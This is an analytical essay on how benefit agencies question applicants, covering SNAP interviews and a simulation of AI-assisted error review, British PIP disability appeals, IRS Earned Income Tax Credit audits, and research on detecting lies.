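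Skipping interviews can take workers more time than holding them. Utah's workers spent an average of 1.9 hours on a new application without an interview and 1.1 hours on one with an interview. Nearly all of the difference came from checking information, which took 74 minutes instead of 17. Some workers did not trust the database information and kept looking, while others struggled to reach applicants to clear up a single point. In the usual procedure, the applicant has to call, and the worker can settle everything at once.

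In Oregon, eligibility workers spent 57 minutes on each application without the interview, compared with 74 with it. These times leave out the front-desk staff who had taken on some of the work, and they come from only 21 workers, who recorded their own activities for a week under a temporary procedure. A permanent system might improve on both times. In Utah, which is supposed to decide applications from people in urgent need within seven days, the share decided on time fell by 7 percentage points without the interview.

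An agency that questions only some people also has to be willing to decide a case from the information on file when it cannot reach someone. Otherwise the phone call becomes one more required step that people can miss.

### What AI could find in a case file

Software could help choose which files need a second look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), published in November, simulates this idea. States have a new reason to consider it, because a 2025 federal law will make them pay part of SNAP benefit costs if their payment error rate is 6% or more. Their share will be at least 5% of benefit spending, starting in October 2027 as the law now stands, and could exceed a billion dollars a year for some states.

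In the simulation, a caseworker makes a preliminary decision and an experienced colleague checks it before any money is paid. One method chooses cases using a statistical risk score, which predicts how likely a case is to contain an error but not where the error is. A second uses a language model that reads the file and flags specific problems, such as a wage that differs from the payslip or a calculation that breaks the state's rules. A third uses the risk scores to decide which flags reviewers check first, and then has them search the cases without flags.

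Chohlas-Wood simulated AI-assisted review using errors that government auditors found in 2024, rather than running a language model on real files. The simulation assumes that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags would be right. It also assumes that a reviewer takes five minutes to check a flag and, if the flag is right, corrects the error 80% of the time. Without a flag, the reviewer takes ten minutes to search one part of a file, such as all the earnings information, and has a 50% chance of correcting whatever is wrong there.

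On these assumptions, the combined method reduces error rates to below 6% in 26 of the 27 states and districts where they are high. Risk scores alone do so in 25, and AI flags alone in 19. Where both the combined method and risk scores succeed, risk scores typically require about seven times as much of reviewers' time. The figures exclude the cost of building the system.

Much of this saving follows from the assumptions. A reviewer can check 12 flags an hour, of which about 10 are correct, and corrects nearly eight errors. The same reviewer can search only six parts of a file in an hour and corrects 0.6 errors if one part in five contains an error. The advantage shrinks but doesn't disappear when the assumptions change. If ordinary searches succeed 90% of the time, for example, risk scores still cost 2.5 times as much as the combined method. It is still unknown whether flags would be right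 four times out of five in practice.

Chohlas-Wood assumes in the simulation that AI cannot flag information that applicants left out or withheld. If an applicant has a job and never mentions it, the payslips, the form and the calculation may still agree. Massachusetts therefore stays above 6% with AI flags alone, because the reviewers run out of flags to check. In an alternative version where AI can also detect undisclosed facts, flags alone are enough in all 27 places instead of 19.

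We know about many of these hidden errors only because the auditors who produced the data interviewed the recipients again and collected new evidence about their circumstances.

The simulation may therefore overstate how many errors human reviewers would correct. In the simulation, a successful ten-minute search corrects every error in that part of the case, including income the applicant never disclosed. Rereading the file would not reveal that income. A reviewer would have to call the applicant or an employer, or search other records, and the applicant might not answer or might repeat the omission. The combined method relies on these searches to correct what AI misses, so its success in 26 places could be overstated.

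Some omissions are visible in an application. A careful reader could notice that the Oregon applicant listed expenses but no income, and software might too. But the applicant could have been living on savings, help from a relative or an undeclared job, and someone has to ask to find out. Other omissions aren't visible, such as a small cash job when a household's declared income already covers its rent, or a medical expense that an applicant didn't know they could deduct.

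The simulation does not measure wrongful denials either. Chohlas-Wood warns that the extra checks could delay approvals or lead to burdensome requests for documents, especially when a flag is wrong. The new federal charge does little to discourage this. A state could lower its payment error rate by demanding more proof from households with irregular earnings, and the rate would not count those that gave up.

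## Oral evidence in British disability benefit appeals

In British disability benefit appeals, the conversation with the claimant comes last, after officials have refused the claim and then reconsidered it, whereas the American food-assistance interviews took place before the decision. In both, people rather than software make every decision.

### From the form to the tribunal

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps disabled people with extra living costs. About 4 million people in England and Wales are entitled to it, according to the official statistics in *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). Claimants fill in a form about everyday activities such as cooking, washing and finding their way around. A health professional, usually working for a private contractor, then assesses them and writes a report. An official at DWP, the benefits department, scores each activity, and the total determines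 the award. In the quarter ending in April 2026, 44% of new claims that reached an assessment succeeded, down from 50% a year earlier, according to Benefits and Work's *PIP assessments continue to get tougher*.

The claimant has therefore answered questions before the decision, but the official who makes it relies largely on someone else's account of the answers. The U.S. Supreme Court distrusted a similar arrangement in *Goldberg*.

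The rules also give a good interviewer plenty to ask about, because claimants count as able to do something only if they can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, repeatedly and in a reasonable time. Someone who writes that she can cook may mean that she can fry an egg but then has to lie down for an hour. Medical reports like those the court trusted in *Mathews* may not mention this.

Since 2013, a claimant who disagrees with a decision has had to ask DWP for a "mandatory reconsideration" before appealing. *Lapse of Judgment*, a report by Prager for the think tank Policy Exchange, says that DWP staff have been able to call claimants for more evidence at this stage since 2019, but that it is unclear how often they do. The next step is an appeal to an independent tribunal. DWP can still change its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing, in which case the appeal "lapses". At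 the hearing in a PIP case, a judge, a doctor and a disability expert question the claimant.

From 2020 to 2024, DWP made about 3.3 million PIP decisions after an assessment. Claimants asked for reconsideration of about 680,000, and officials changed the award in about a fifth of the cases they completed. About 224,000 cases, or 7% of the original decisions, went on to appeal, so the appeal results are weak evidence about the rest.

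Most claimants who reach a hearing win. In the second quarter of 2026, tribunals found for the claimant in 60% of the social security cases they heard, according to *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* (2026). For PIP alone, the rate was 63% in the third quarter of 2025, down five percentage points from a year earlier, according to Benefits and Work's *More PIP appeals fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years*.

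These rates exclude lapsed appeals, in which DWP changes its decision in the claimant's favour before a hearing. Of the PIP appeals that closed in 2023–24, tribunals overturned DWP's decision in 44%, and another 33% lapsed. Claimants got a better decision in about three-quarters of closed appeals, though in a lapsed appeal the change can mean more points without more money.

### The recorded reasons for reversals

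When a tribunal overturns a PIP decision, DWP records one reason from the tribunal's decision notice. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment* (2024), an answer to a parliamentary question, gives the yearly totals. The table shows some of them.

| Recorded reason | 2014 | 2015 | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing oral evidence | 1,100 (75%) | 14,700 (67%) | 26,200 (43%) | 11,800 (26%) | 11,800 (37%) |
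| Different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 200 (14%) | 2,900 (13%) | 24,600 (41%) | 26,100 (58%) | 17,500 (56%) |
| New documents | 100 (6%) | 2,000 (9%) | 2,600 (4%) | 1,900 (4%) | 300 (1%) |
| Other | 100 (4%) | 2,300 (10%) | 7,100 (12%) | 5,000 (11%) | 2,000 (6%) |

The share of reversals attributed to oral evidence fell from 75% to 37%, but the number rose by more than three-quarters between 2015 and 2019. The share fell because reversals on the same facts increased more than eightfold. The 2014 figures are a weak baseline because PIP was new that year and they cover only about 1,500 reversals.

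The number of reversals based on oral evidence dropped sharply in 2020, when the pandemic closed hearing rooms. Tribunals held many hearings by telephone, and judges began to sort cases on paper and offer some claimants a provisional decision. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, describes the use of provisional decisions and recommends ending it, partly because people might accept less than they were due. A decision made from the file can't rest on oral evidence, so the practice may have moved some reversals into the "same facts" row, though it can't explain why that row grew before 2020.

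The fall in new documents may partly reflect lapsed appeals. If a claimant sends in a convincing medical letter before the hearing, DWP can concede, and the case never enters the table. The share of PIP appeals that lapsed rose from 19% of those lodged in 2018–19 to 42% in 2020–21. It fell back to 22% by 2022–23, but new documents stayed at 1%, so something else must have changed too.

The categories are also hard to tell apart. For example, a claimant might write on her form that walking hurts, while her assessor reports that she can walk 200 metres. The panel asks how she gets to the shop, she describes resting at each bench on the way, and the panel now believes her form. This could count as oral evidence, because the detail about the benches is new, or as a different conclusion on the same facts, because the pain was already in the file. DWP warns that its single recorded reason may not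 give the full story.

The 37% could therefore be well below the share of reversals in which questioning made a difference. It could also be too high if some of the "oral evidence" repeated what was already in the file. *Remodelling social security appeals (again)* (Thomas and Tomlinson, 2018) reports that DWP regularly attributes its lost appeals to new evidence, which is a more comfortable explanation for the department than having misjudged the evidence it had.

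Sir Ernest Ryder, then the senior judge in charge of tribunals, blamed the original decisions. Thomas and Tomlinson report his view that 60% of cases were "no-brainers", where nothing in the law or facts would make DWP win. If he was right, a competent paper review could have corrected many of these decisions without a hearing.

### Why paper appeals fail more often

Appellants can choose to have the tribunal decide from the papers alone, and those who do win much less often. The UK Administrative Justice Institute, a research network, found that tribunals allowed 48% of oral social security appeals and 15% of paper ones, according to a passage that welfare advisers quoted in Jo_Smith's forum thread, *Stats on appeals success*. In immigration appeals, the figures were 50% and 29%. Social security appeals showed a similar gap in 1997, when tribunals allowed 43.6% of oral appeals and 12.9%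 of paper ones, according to Hansard (1999).

The Institute cautioned that people with a good chance of winning may be more likely to attend. In another thread, *Oral hearings to be scrapped* (2016), advisers discussing its analysis asked how someone without a representative would know their case was strong. In their experience, people chose a paper decision because they were afraid, or because letters from an office in Liverpool made them think they would have to travel there. One adviser could recall only one or two clients in a decade who were able to attend but still preferred a paper decision after learning what a hearing involved.

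But selection can matter even if claimants don't know how strong their cases are. An adviser who persuades a client to attend may also help to collect medical evidence, which would make hearings look more effective than they are. Selection could also make hearings look less effective, because severe anxiety can both strengthen a disability claim and put someone off attending. *Deciding appeals in the absence of claimants*, by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), describes two claimants with mental health problems who chose to have their appeals decided on paper and lost. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, set both decisions aside because the panels should have considered holding a hearing.

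### One case before 66 panels

Thomas and Genn (2013), in *Understanding tribunal decision-making*, removed this selection problem by giving the same case to 66 real tribunal panels. The case concerned Disability Living Allowance, which PIP has largely replaced for working-age adults. DWP had refused a mother's claim for her ten-year-old son, who had ADHD. Thomas and Genn chose the case because it was finely balanced and had divided the panel that originally heard it.

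Some panels read only the original papers. Others also watched a filmed reconstruction of the hearing. A third group did not see the film, but their papers included the new information that had come out at the hearing, such as details of the boy's medication, his behaviour at night and his violence towards his family.

| What the panel received | Appeal allowed | Members who would have adjourned |
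|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 24% | 88% |
| Original papers and film of the hearing | 60% | 44% |
| Papers with the hearing's new information | 50% | 86% |

The gap between 24% and 60% is about as large as the one in real appeals for this benefit, where tribunals allowed 18% on paper and 46% after a hearing. A hearing can thus produce a gap of this size even when the cases are equally strong. Selection may still play a part in the real figures, because a hearing is especially likely to change the outcome of a case on which panels disagree.

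Thomas and Genn conclude that most of the benefit comes from the information, since panels with the fuller papers decided much like those who saw the film. They blame DWP's claim form for failing to obtain it. The conclusion is plausible, but only 30 panels decided on paper, across both versions of the papers. If half of them received each version, the difference between 50% and 60% has a margin of error of about 30 points, and the difference between 24% and 50% could also be chance. Only the gap between the original papers and the film is clearly too large to be chance.

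The fuller papers also depended on questioning, because the researchers had written down what emerged when another panel asked the mother about her son. A better form could have collected some of this information, but only if its designer had known what to ask.

The adjournment figures suggest that the film did more than convey facts. Almost all the members who wanted to adjourn were hoping for official medical evidence of the diagnosis. Seeing the mother on film halved the demand for this evidence, while reading the same information in a letter from her barely reduced it. Members were also most likely to believe her if they had seen her. Of those who saw the film, 44% were very or completely confident in their decision on care needs, compared with 24% of those who read the fuller papers. Yet the film didn't verify the diagnosis any better than the letter did. Thomas and Genn note that she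 presented her evidence reasonably well and ask whether a less articulate parent would have been as believable.

Part of the effect may have come before the hearing. After reading the original papers, 51% of the members who knew there would be a hearing leaned towards refusal, compared with 63% of those who expected to decide on paper.

The hearing increased the share of panels that allowed the appeal from 24% to 60%. Nobody knows whether the boy was entitled to the benefit, so the hearing made panels more accurate if he was and less accurate if he wasn't.

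### Are the reversals corrections?

Welfare organisations generally see the reversals as corrections of bad decisions. CPAG's *Transforming tribunals* says a hearing is often the first chance for people to explain the facts of their case and discuss what happened at their medical examination. Disability Rights UK adds that many claimants don't know the legal criteria, so a tribunal that has only the papers cannot fill the gaps. On this view, officials could have found the same facts by asking. DWP's own figures partly support this. In a pilot that Thomas and Genn cite, panels attributed 71% of their reversals of Disability Living Allowance decisions to information from the hearing.

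The share of decisions that officials changed at reconsideration was similar before and after DWP introduced calls in 2019. It was about 22% in July 2018, according to Disability Rights UK, and about 21% for PIP by April 2025, according to Prager. Officials may make few calls or ask the wrong questions. Asking may also not be enough, because tribunals may judge the same answers differently, which would fit the growing number of reversals on the same facts.

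Prager argues that appeals have become a "second gateway" to the benefit. Claimants bring new evidence, and the tribunal assesses them afresh instead of checking DWP's decision. This gives officials little reason to get the decision right the first time. Prager wants tribunals to decide only whether the original decision was correct on the evidence and testimony available then. Fewer appeals would presumably succeed.

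That standard seems fair to officials but could be very unfair to claimants. The woman who rests at every bench would lose if she first mentioned the benches at the hearing. The official would have decided reasonably, but she would still have been wrongly denied a benefit she had qualified for all along.

Some of Prager's other points are stronger. When an award comes up for renewal, DWP generally has to show that the claimant's condition has improved. If it can't, tribunals often restore the award, even if they think the original award was a mistake. Such a reversal may be legally correct and still leave an ineligible person with the benefit. Hearings can also be one-sided, since DWP sent a representative to only 30% of PIP hearings in 2023–24. Panels ask their own questions, but usually nobody is there to argue that an answer contradicts the file.

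Prager also reports large, unexplained differences between tribunal venues. These could mean that some panels are too generous or others too strict. They could also reflect differences in the cases, since Thomas and Genn found that panels in three regions reached similar final decisions on the same case.

Prager doesn't defend DWP's original decisions, however. In 2023–24, about 4,900 people who had no award before a PIP hearing were given the highest rate of both parts of the benefit, now worth £187.45 a week. They made up 14% of successful hearings, compared with 9% four years earlier. A panel that merely gave claimants the benefit of the doubt should mostly move borderline cases over a threshold, so changes this large suggest that somebody made a serious mistake. In another 2,100 cases, DWP itself made the same change before a hearing, so no lenient panel was involved.

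### What would settle the dispute

A high reversal rate could come from careless officials or lenient panels, so the rate can't show which side is right. The best evidence would come from reassessing a random sample of claimants, including some who lost their appeal and some who never appealed. Assessors who didn't know what DWP or the tribunal had decided would interview the claimants, obtain their medical records and, where possible, speak to someone who sees them daily. Even careful assessors would disagree about some cases, so at least two should judge each one.

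A cheaper option would be for DWP to use its annual check of randomly chosen claims to compare PIP awards made by tribunals with those made by officials. This would show whether the tribunals' awards are more often wrong. For the comparison to be fair, the reviewers would have to apply the same standard to both groups and not defer to the tribunal.

DWP could test whether officials could have obtained the facts themselves by randomly choosing half of the claims it is about to refuse and having the decision-maker call those claimants first. If DWP's critics are right, the calls should lead to more awards and fewer successful appeals, and a later reassessment should find that most of the additional awards were correct. If the calls changed little and tribunals kept overturning the refusals, the disagreement would be about judgment rather than missing facts. Thomas and Genn suggest a related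 test, in which DWP officials would decide the boy's case using the fuller version of it.

### Telephone and video hearings

Prager wants hearings to be remote by default, with a right to ask for an in-person hearing. Prager thinks video keeps many of the advantages of meeting in person, but that telephone hearings are harder for claimants and often produce poorer evidence. Disability Rights UK worries about people who have only a smartphone, and about people with conditions such as fibromyalgia, which don't appear on scans, so the panel has to decide whether it believes them. CPAG prefers hearings in person but accepts that a telephone call can be better for someone with agoraphobia.

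There is little evidence on how the format of a hearing affects its result. English tribunals overturned 71% of the social security decisions they heard in 2020–21, when remote hearings were common, and 61% the year after. People evidently could still win at remote hearings. But judges were also sorting cases on paper during the pandemic, and DWP's attendance at PIP hearings rose from 6% to 30% between those two years, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of telephone hearings.

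The Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Digital Services Evaluation* (2025) analysed more than 500,000 PIP appeals and could draw no firm conclusion about whether digital reform had affected outcomes. It compared appeals submitted online with those submitted on paper, not the different ways panels heard them.

Thomas and Genn's experiment offers some indirect support for video, because the panels that allowed 60% of the appeals saw the mother only on a screen. However, those panels couldn't ask her questions, and she had been filmed talking to people in the same room at the original hearing. Someone speaking to a laptop alone at home might say less.

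The way the tribunal service presents the options may matter as much as the technology. In the Upper Tribunal case *MM v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the appellant, MM, had chosen a decision on the papers. The service told MM by email that a telephone hearing was still possible but that MM would have to give reasons for requesting one, and it didn't mention video. In another case, the Upper Tribunal held that a panel with doubts about an appellant's credibility should have switched from paper to an oral hearing so that he could respond. That ruling protects people who chose paper without realising that the panel might not believe them, but only if someone appeals again.

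Publishing success rates for each type of hearing would help show whether the format affects outcomes. Law Centre NI (2026) gives separate figures for remote and in-person hearings in Northern Ireland. Such rates would still mix the effect of the format with differences between the people who choose it. Many appellants probably have no strong preference between telephone and video, so the tribunal service could assign those people to one or the other at random.

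## Automated tax-credit audits in the United States

In British disability cases, the tribunal questions claimants only after officials have refused them twice. American taxpayers whose tax credits are audited often speak to the tax agency, the IRS, much earlier, because they call it themselves. But many seem to finish these calls without knowing which documents would settle the case.

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supplements the earnings of people on low and moderate incomes and pays more to those with children. It is refundable, so people whose credit exceeds their tax bill receive the difference in cash. For the 2017 tax year, 26.2 million workers and families received about $64.5 billion, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Making the EITC Work for Taxpayers and the Government*.

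Most of the evidence about these audits comes from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers in disputes with the agency. Its head, the National Taxpayer Advocate, must report to Congress each year on the most serious problems taxpayers face, and the IRS cannot alter the report. Nina Olson, who held the post until 2019, had founded a legal clinic for low-income taxpayers and had once received the credit. The office's role gives it more reason to look for eligible people whom the IRS turned away than for ineligible people whom it paid. However, the results it counts are mostly decisions by other parts of the IRS, so its figures are more reliable than its explanations of them.

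### An audit by post

MacNabb (2012), in *Study of Tax Court Cases In Which the IRS Conceded the Taxpayer*, written for the Advocate, describes the audit procedure. A computer at a processing centre generates a letter that tells the taxpayer about the audit and asks for proof. It may also say that the IRS is withholding the part of the refund that comes from the credit. The letter doesn't name an employee responsible for the case. A taxpayer who calls reaches the next available examiner, who may not have the file and may not be the person who decides.

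If the taxpayer doesn't answer, the IRS disallows the credit, and the same computer system eventually produces a formal notice of the tax due. The taxpayer has 90 days to petition the U.S. Tax Court. Software can therefore handle an unanswered case from the first letter to the refusal. If the taxpayer sends documents, an examiner reads them, so for these taxpayers the later studies compare one kind of human review with another.

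The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *EITC Audits* reports that the IRS closed nearly 260,000 audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit in fiscal year 2022, and that almost 38% ended with no response from the taxpayer. In another 25%, the taxpayer took part but neither accepted the IRS's conclusion nor appealed, and the IRS changed the return. Only 18% ended with no change, and 1,223 taxpayers, about one in 200, went to court. The main source of help was a telephone line, where 44% of callers reached a person.

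Some taxpayers who don't reply to the audit letter are presumably ineligible and have nothing to send. Others never saw the letter or didn't understand it. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *EITC Audits Will Once Again Begin* cites an earlier study in which more than a quarter of taxpayers did not realise from the letter that the IRS was auditing them.

Most of the money that people wrongly claim involves children who don't meet the rules, and three-quarters of those errors concern the requirement that the child live with the taxpayer for more than half the year. The IRS receives wage records from employers but has no similar record of where each child lives. A parent knows this, and a school or landlord can often confirm it.

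### Cases the IRS conceded

MacNabb's study examined what happened before the IRS conceded cases it had pursued to the Tax Court. In fiscal year 2010, the IRS fully conceded 734 cases involving the credit without a trial. Experienced staff from the Advocate's office read the files for a random sample of 256 of these cases.

| What happened | Cases out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Taxpayer spoke to the IRS before going to court | 162 (63%) |
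| Taxpayer supplied documents that the IRS finally accepted | 201 (78%) |
| Taxpayer supplied them only after going to court | 136 (53%) |
| Examiner had rejected documents that the IRS later accepted | 50 (20%) |
| Examiner had misapplied the law | 13 (5%) |

The 162 taxpayers who spoke to the IRS before going to court did so an average of five times, and one spoke to it 21 times. Of the 136 taxpayers who sent the decisive documents only after going to court, 83 had already spoken to the IRS. MacNabb thinks the most likely explanation is that examiners did not make clear what they needed, while the officials who took over the cases did.

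After a taxpayer went to court, the case usually passed to an appeals officer or an IRS lawyer, who had more training and more freedom to judge the evidence. These officials also seem to have been more willing to call taxpayers. The IRS made the first call in 14 of the 162 cases where the taxpayer spoke to it before going to court, and in 32 of the 54 where the taxpayer first spoke to it afterwards.

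The files don't record what the examiners said on the phone, so MacNabb's explanation is an inference. Some people may have needed more time to find their papers. In 47 cases somebody else had claimed the same child, perhaps after a divorce or identity theft. The taxpayers in those cases were slightly more likely to have called early and sent documents late. A court case may also have made people search harder.

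The later officials may also have been more lenient. Their job is to settle cases, and unlike examiners they can concede one because the IRS might lose at trial. When IRS managers raised this point, MacNabb's team rechecked the files and found 13 cases that the IRS had conceded for that reason and 160 that it clearly had not. MacNabb concludes that the risk of losing was rarely the reason, but the records for the other 83 cases were unclear or missing. Even so, the taxpayer seems to have won on the evidence in most of the sample.

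The sample includes only cases that the IRS conceded in full, so it leaves out everyone who lost, settled for part of the money or never went to court. It is unsurprising that 78% of people who won had supplied acceptable documents, though that share would be remarkable for audits in general. The study also cannot show how often a call to an examiner solved the problem, because those cases never reached the court.

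The people in the sample were also unusually persistent. More than a third had a representative at some stage, compared with 3% in ordinary audits of the credit. The IRS carried out 585,202 audits of the credit in fiscal year 2010, about 800 for every case it conceded. MacNabb finds the 5% rate of legal error worrying for audits in general. That rate is a reason to check other audits, but it isn't an estimate of their error rate, because mistakes should be more common in cases the IRS conceded.

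In 99 of the cases the taxpayers won, they got no refund until the audit was over, and they waited an average of 513 days after filing their returns. The average credit in the sample was $3,479, and the average income was about $17,000.

### Which documents count

IRS audit letters include a list of acceptable evidence, such as school or medical records, or a letter from a landlord or place of worship that gives names, an address and dates. The rules about qualifying children are also public. A parent can therefore know exactly which fact matters and still not know whether a particular document proves it.

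Wilson, Beers and colleagues (2007), in *Impact of Taxpayer Representation on the Outcome of Earned Income Credit Audits*, report that taxpayers often send school records for a single school year to show that a child lived with them. A school year that runs from September to June covers at most six months of either calendar year, and the law requires the child to have lived with the taxpayer for more than half the year, so the IRS treats the proof as insufficient. But the record isn't evidence that the child lived elsewhere, and the parent could probably get the next year's record from the same school office. An examiner who explained this could settle the matter in one call, whereas sending the same list of documents again might produce the same record.

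In this conversation, the more important information goes from the reviewer to the taxpayer. The parent already has the proof, or can get it, but needs someone to say what is missing. The food-assistance interviews in Oregon and Utah seemed to help people who had earnings in the same way. Helping taxpayers like this is also fairly safe, because the IRS still bases its decision on documents it can check. In MacNabb's sample, officials accepted testimony in place of documents in only 44 of the 256 cases.

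Questioning taxpayers only works if the examiner knows which evidence is good enough. In 32 of the 50 cases where an examiner rejected documents that the IRS later accepted, the documents were on the IRS manual's list of acceptable evidence. In the other 18 they weren't on the list, which had no general category for other credible evidence. MacNabb blames training that teaches examiners to apply fixed if-then rules. A father whose name is missing from the birth certificate, and whose child is too young for school, may have no documents that fit those rules. Of the 13 taxpayers who lost the credit because an examiner misapplied the law, 12 had spoken to the IRS before going to court.

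The Advocate has since worked with the IRS on a form that landlords, clergy and others can use to confirm where a child lived. The Advocate's own staff have a list of alternative documents and try to find out what each taxpayer can produce. The Advocate wants IRS examiners to do the same, and the IRS to assign each postal audit to a single employee. The IRS could test that proposal by assigning a random share of audits to named examiners who have the same training and follow the same rules as other examiners.

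### Reopened audits and representatives

In 2004 the Advocate's researchers found that when the IRS reopened closed audits, 40% of people who dealt only with IRS examiners recovered some of the credit, as did 45% of those who had the Advocate's help. MacNabb says both groups received better communication than usual.

Ordinary examiners therefore did nearly as well as the Advocate's staff, although the two groups may have had different kinds of cases. It is unclear how much of the recovery came from better communication, because MacNabb gives no rate for audits that the IRS reopened in the usual way. People who ask for another review are also likely to have better cases than those who don't, as in Shavell's model of appeals.

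Wilson and colleagues compared 11,411 taxpayers who had a lawyer, accountant or other representative during the audit with about 317,000 who did not. All of them had claimed the credit for 2002.

| Result of the audit | With a representative | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the whole credit | 47.3% | 22.3% |
| Kept part of it | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| Lost all of it | 47.8% | 74.4% |

The large gap suggests that someone who knows the system can help eligible people prove their case. But taxpayers chose whether to get a representative, and those with strong cases have more reason to pay for one, or may find it easier to persuade a clinic to help. Clients of lawyers and accountants kept the whole credit 52% of the time, compared with 44.5% for clients of less qualified representatives. Wilson and colleagues attribute this difference to training, although it could also reflect stronger cases.

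Part of the gap may come from whether people replied. The study removed taxpayers whose letters came back undelivered, but apparently not those who received a letter and ignored it, which hardly anyone with an active representative would do. If 38% of the people without a representative never replied, as in 2022, then about 36% of those who did reply kept the whole credit, and the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to about 11. Getting people to reply might therefore achieve a good part of what representatives seem to achieve.

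A representative could also help an ineligible client find convincing documents. Wilson and colleagues mention that the IRS must guard against this, but their figures come from the IRS's decisions and can't measure how many of those decisions were right.

### Refunds frozen without notice

In the early 2000s, IRS criminal investigators froze hundreds of thousands of refunds a year that they suspected were fraudulent. Staff reviewed each claim on paper and decided whether it was fraudulent, without telling the taxpayer about the review or asking for evidence.

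More than 28,000 of these taxpayers asked the Advocate for help in one year. Olson (2006), in *Full Text of National Taxpayer Advocate 2005 Report to Congress Available*, describes a random sample of nearly 500 of their cases. In the decided cases, the investigators eventually agreed to pay the full refund or more 66% of the time and part of it another 14% of the time. The taxpayers waited an average of more than eight and a half months. Their median income was $13,330, and the median refund was $3,519.

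The Advocate had an interest in showing that its help worked, but the same investigators who had suspected fraud agreed to pay. The greater problem, as with reversal rates on appeal, is that the sample includes only people who sought help, and nobody had told taxpayers about the freeze. For example, if 80% of the 28,000 were owed something, they would make up only 11% of 200,000 freezes, and the sample can't show how many of the rest were also honest.

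Olson doesn't separate the effects of hearing from the taxpayer and of the Advocate pressing for an answer. Some investigators might have reached the same result by rereading the file or calling an employer. Olson recommended that the IRS notify people of a freeze, let them send documents and decide more quickly.

Holding back refunds is still common. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) counts more than 33 million suspensions of individual returns during processing in fiscal year 2025, including about a million for suspected fraud and 2.9 million for suspected identity theft. Most caused no serious delay, but about 3.6 million taxpayers got their refunds later than normal.

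### Fewer replies since 2023

The same report gives recent results for audits of people with incomes under $50,000. The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it.

| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer did not respond | 47.2% | 53.7% | 64.3% |
| Audit ended with no change | 11.6% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| No change, among those who responded | 22% | 12% | 8% |

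In 2019, 82% of people audited in this income group had claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, so not all of these audits are about the credit. That share may have changed, because the IRS cut its audits of the credit in fiscal year 2024, according to a report by the tax agency's inspector general, TIGTA (*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, 2025).

The fall in audits that end with no change could mean that the IRS has become better at choosing returns with real errors, and so bothers fewer honest people, or that more people are failing to respond. When a taxpayer doesn't respond, the audit ends with a change whether or not the person was eligible. The National Taxpayer Advocate warns that the IRS must not lower its no-change rate by picking people who are unlikely to respond.

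The rise in non-response explains less than half of the fall. If 22% of respondents had still kept their returns unchanged in 2025, the overall rate would have been about 8%, not 2.9%. The rest of the fall occurred among people who responded. The IRS may have chosen their cases better, or examiners may have become harder to satisfy. Distinguishing between these explanations would require reviewing some of the refused claims again.

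The Advocate also worries that examiners spend too little time on each case, because they spent an average of 1.2 hours on each postal audit in this group in 2025, down from 1.5. The average may have fallen only because more audits went unanswered, as the Advocate partly acknowledges. If an unanswered audit takes half an hour, an answered one took about 2.4 hours in both years.

If the IRS trained a model on past audits to choose new ones, it could make the problem worse. In the records, a parent who never opened the letter looks much like someone whose false claim the IRS caught. The model might learn to select people who don't respond to letters, and the no-change rate would then fall even if the model was no better at finding ineligible people. The IRS has more than 65 AI projects, many for enforcing tax law, though the Advocate's examples of AI choosing audits involve large partnerships,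 investment funds and law firms.

The IRS also has fewer people to talk to taxpayers. It shrank from about 102,000 employees to 74,000 during 2025, according to Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS*, and the division that serves taxpayers lost about a fifth of its staff. The agency plans to rely more on technology. In fiscal year 2025, it sent over 35 million calls to automated voice systems, which answered about a quarter of them.

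Paying everyone who claims the credit would be expensive. The IRS's improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion, according to *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026). In a study that began in 2003, the IRS tried asking some claimants for proof in advance, but it abandoned the idea because fewer people claimed the credit and the burden on them increased. Some of those who stopped claiming may have been ineligible, but others may have been eligible but put off by the paperwork.

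The Advocate would rather divide the credit in two. One part would depend only on a worker's own earnings, and the IRS could check wage earners' earnings almost perfectly against employers' records. The other would be a payment for each child. The division would remove the need to question many workers, but the IRS would still have to find out where each child lived.

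## Questioning people who may be lying

A parent in a tax-credit audit who can prove where her child lives wants the examiner to know, but a claimant with an undeclared job wants to hide it. When an agency questions someone who may be hiding something, it is trying to avoid missing fraud, and the reviewer has to decide which answers to believe.

### Judging people by how they seem

Most people are bad at telling lies from truths by how the speaker looks and sounds. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people tried to do this without training or equipment. The participants were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

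Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claimants are lying, and an interviewer with these success rates refuses everyone who seems dishonest. The interviewer refuses 47 liars and 351 honest people. About 12% of the people refused are liars, compared with 10% of all claimants, so the interviewer does little better than picking names at random.

*Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* points out that the same evidence can be described more encouragingly. With so much data, the gap between 54% accuracy and the 50% expected from guessing is far too large to be chance, and researchers who ask for honesty ratings consistently find that people rate truths as more honest than lies. People have some ability to detect lies, but it is too weak to be a basis for deciding anyone's claim.

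Experience doesn't seem to help much at detecting lies. According to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, people whose work should give them practice, such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, average about 54.5% accuracy, and novices about 53.3%.

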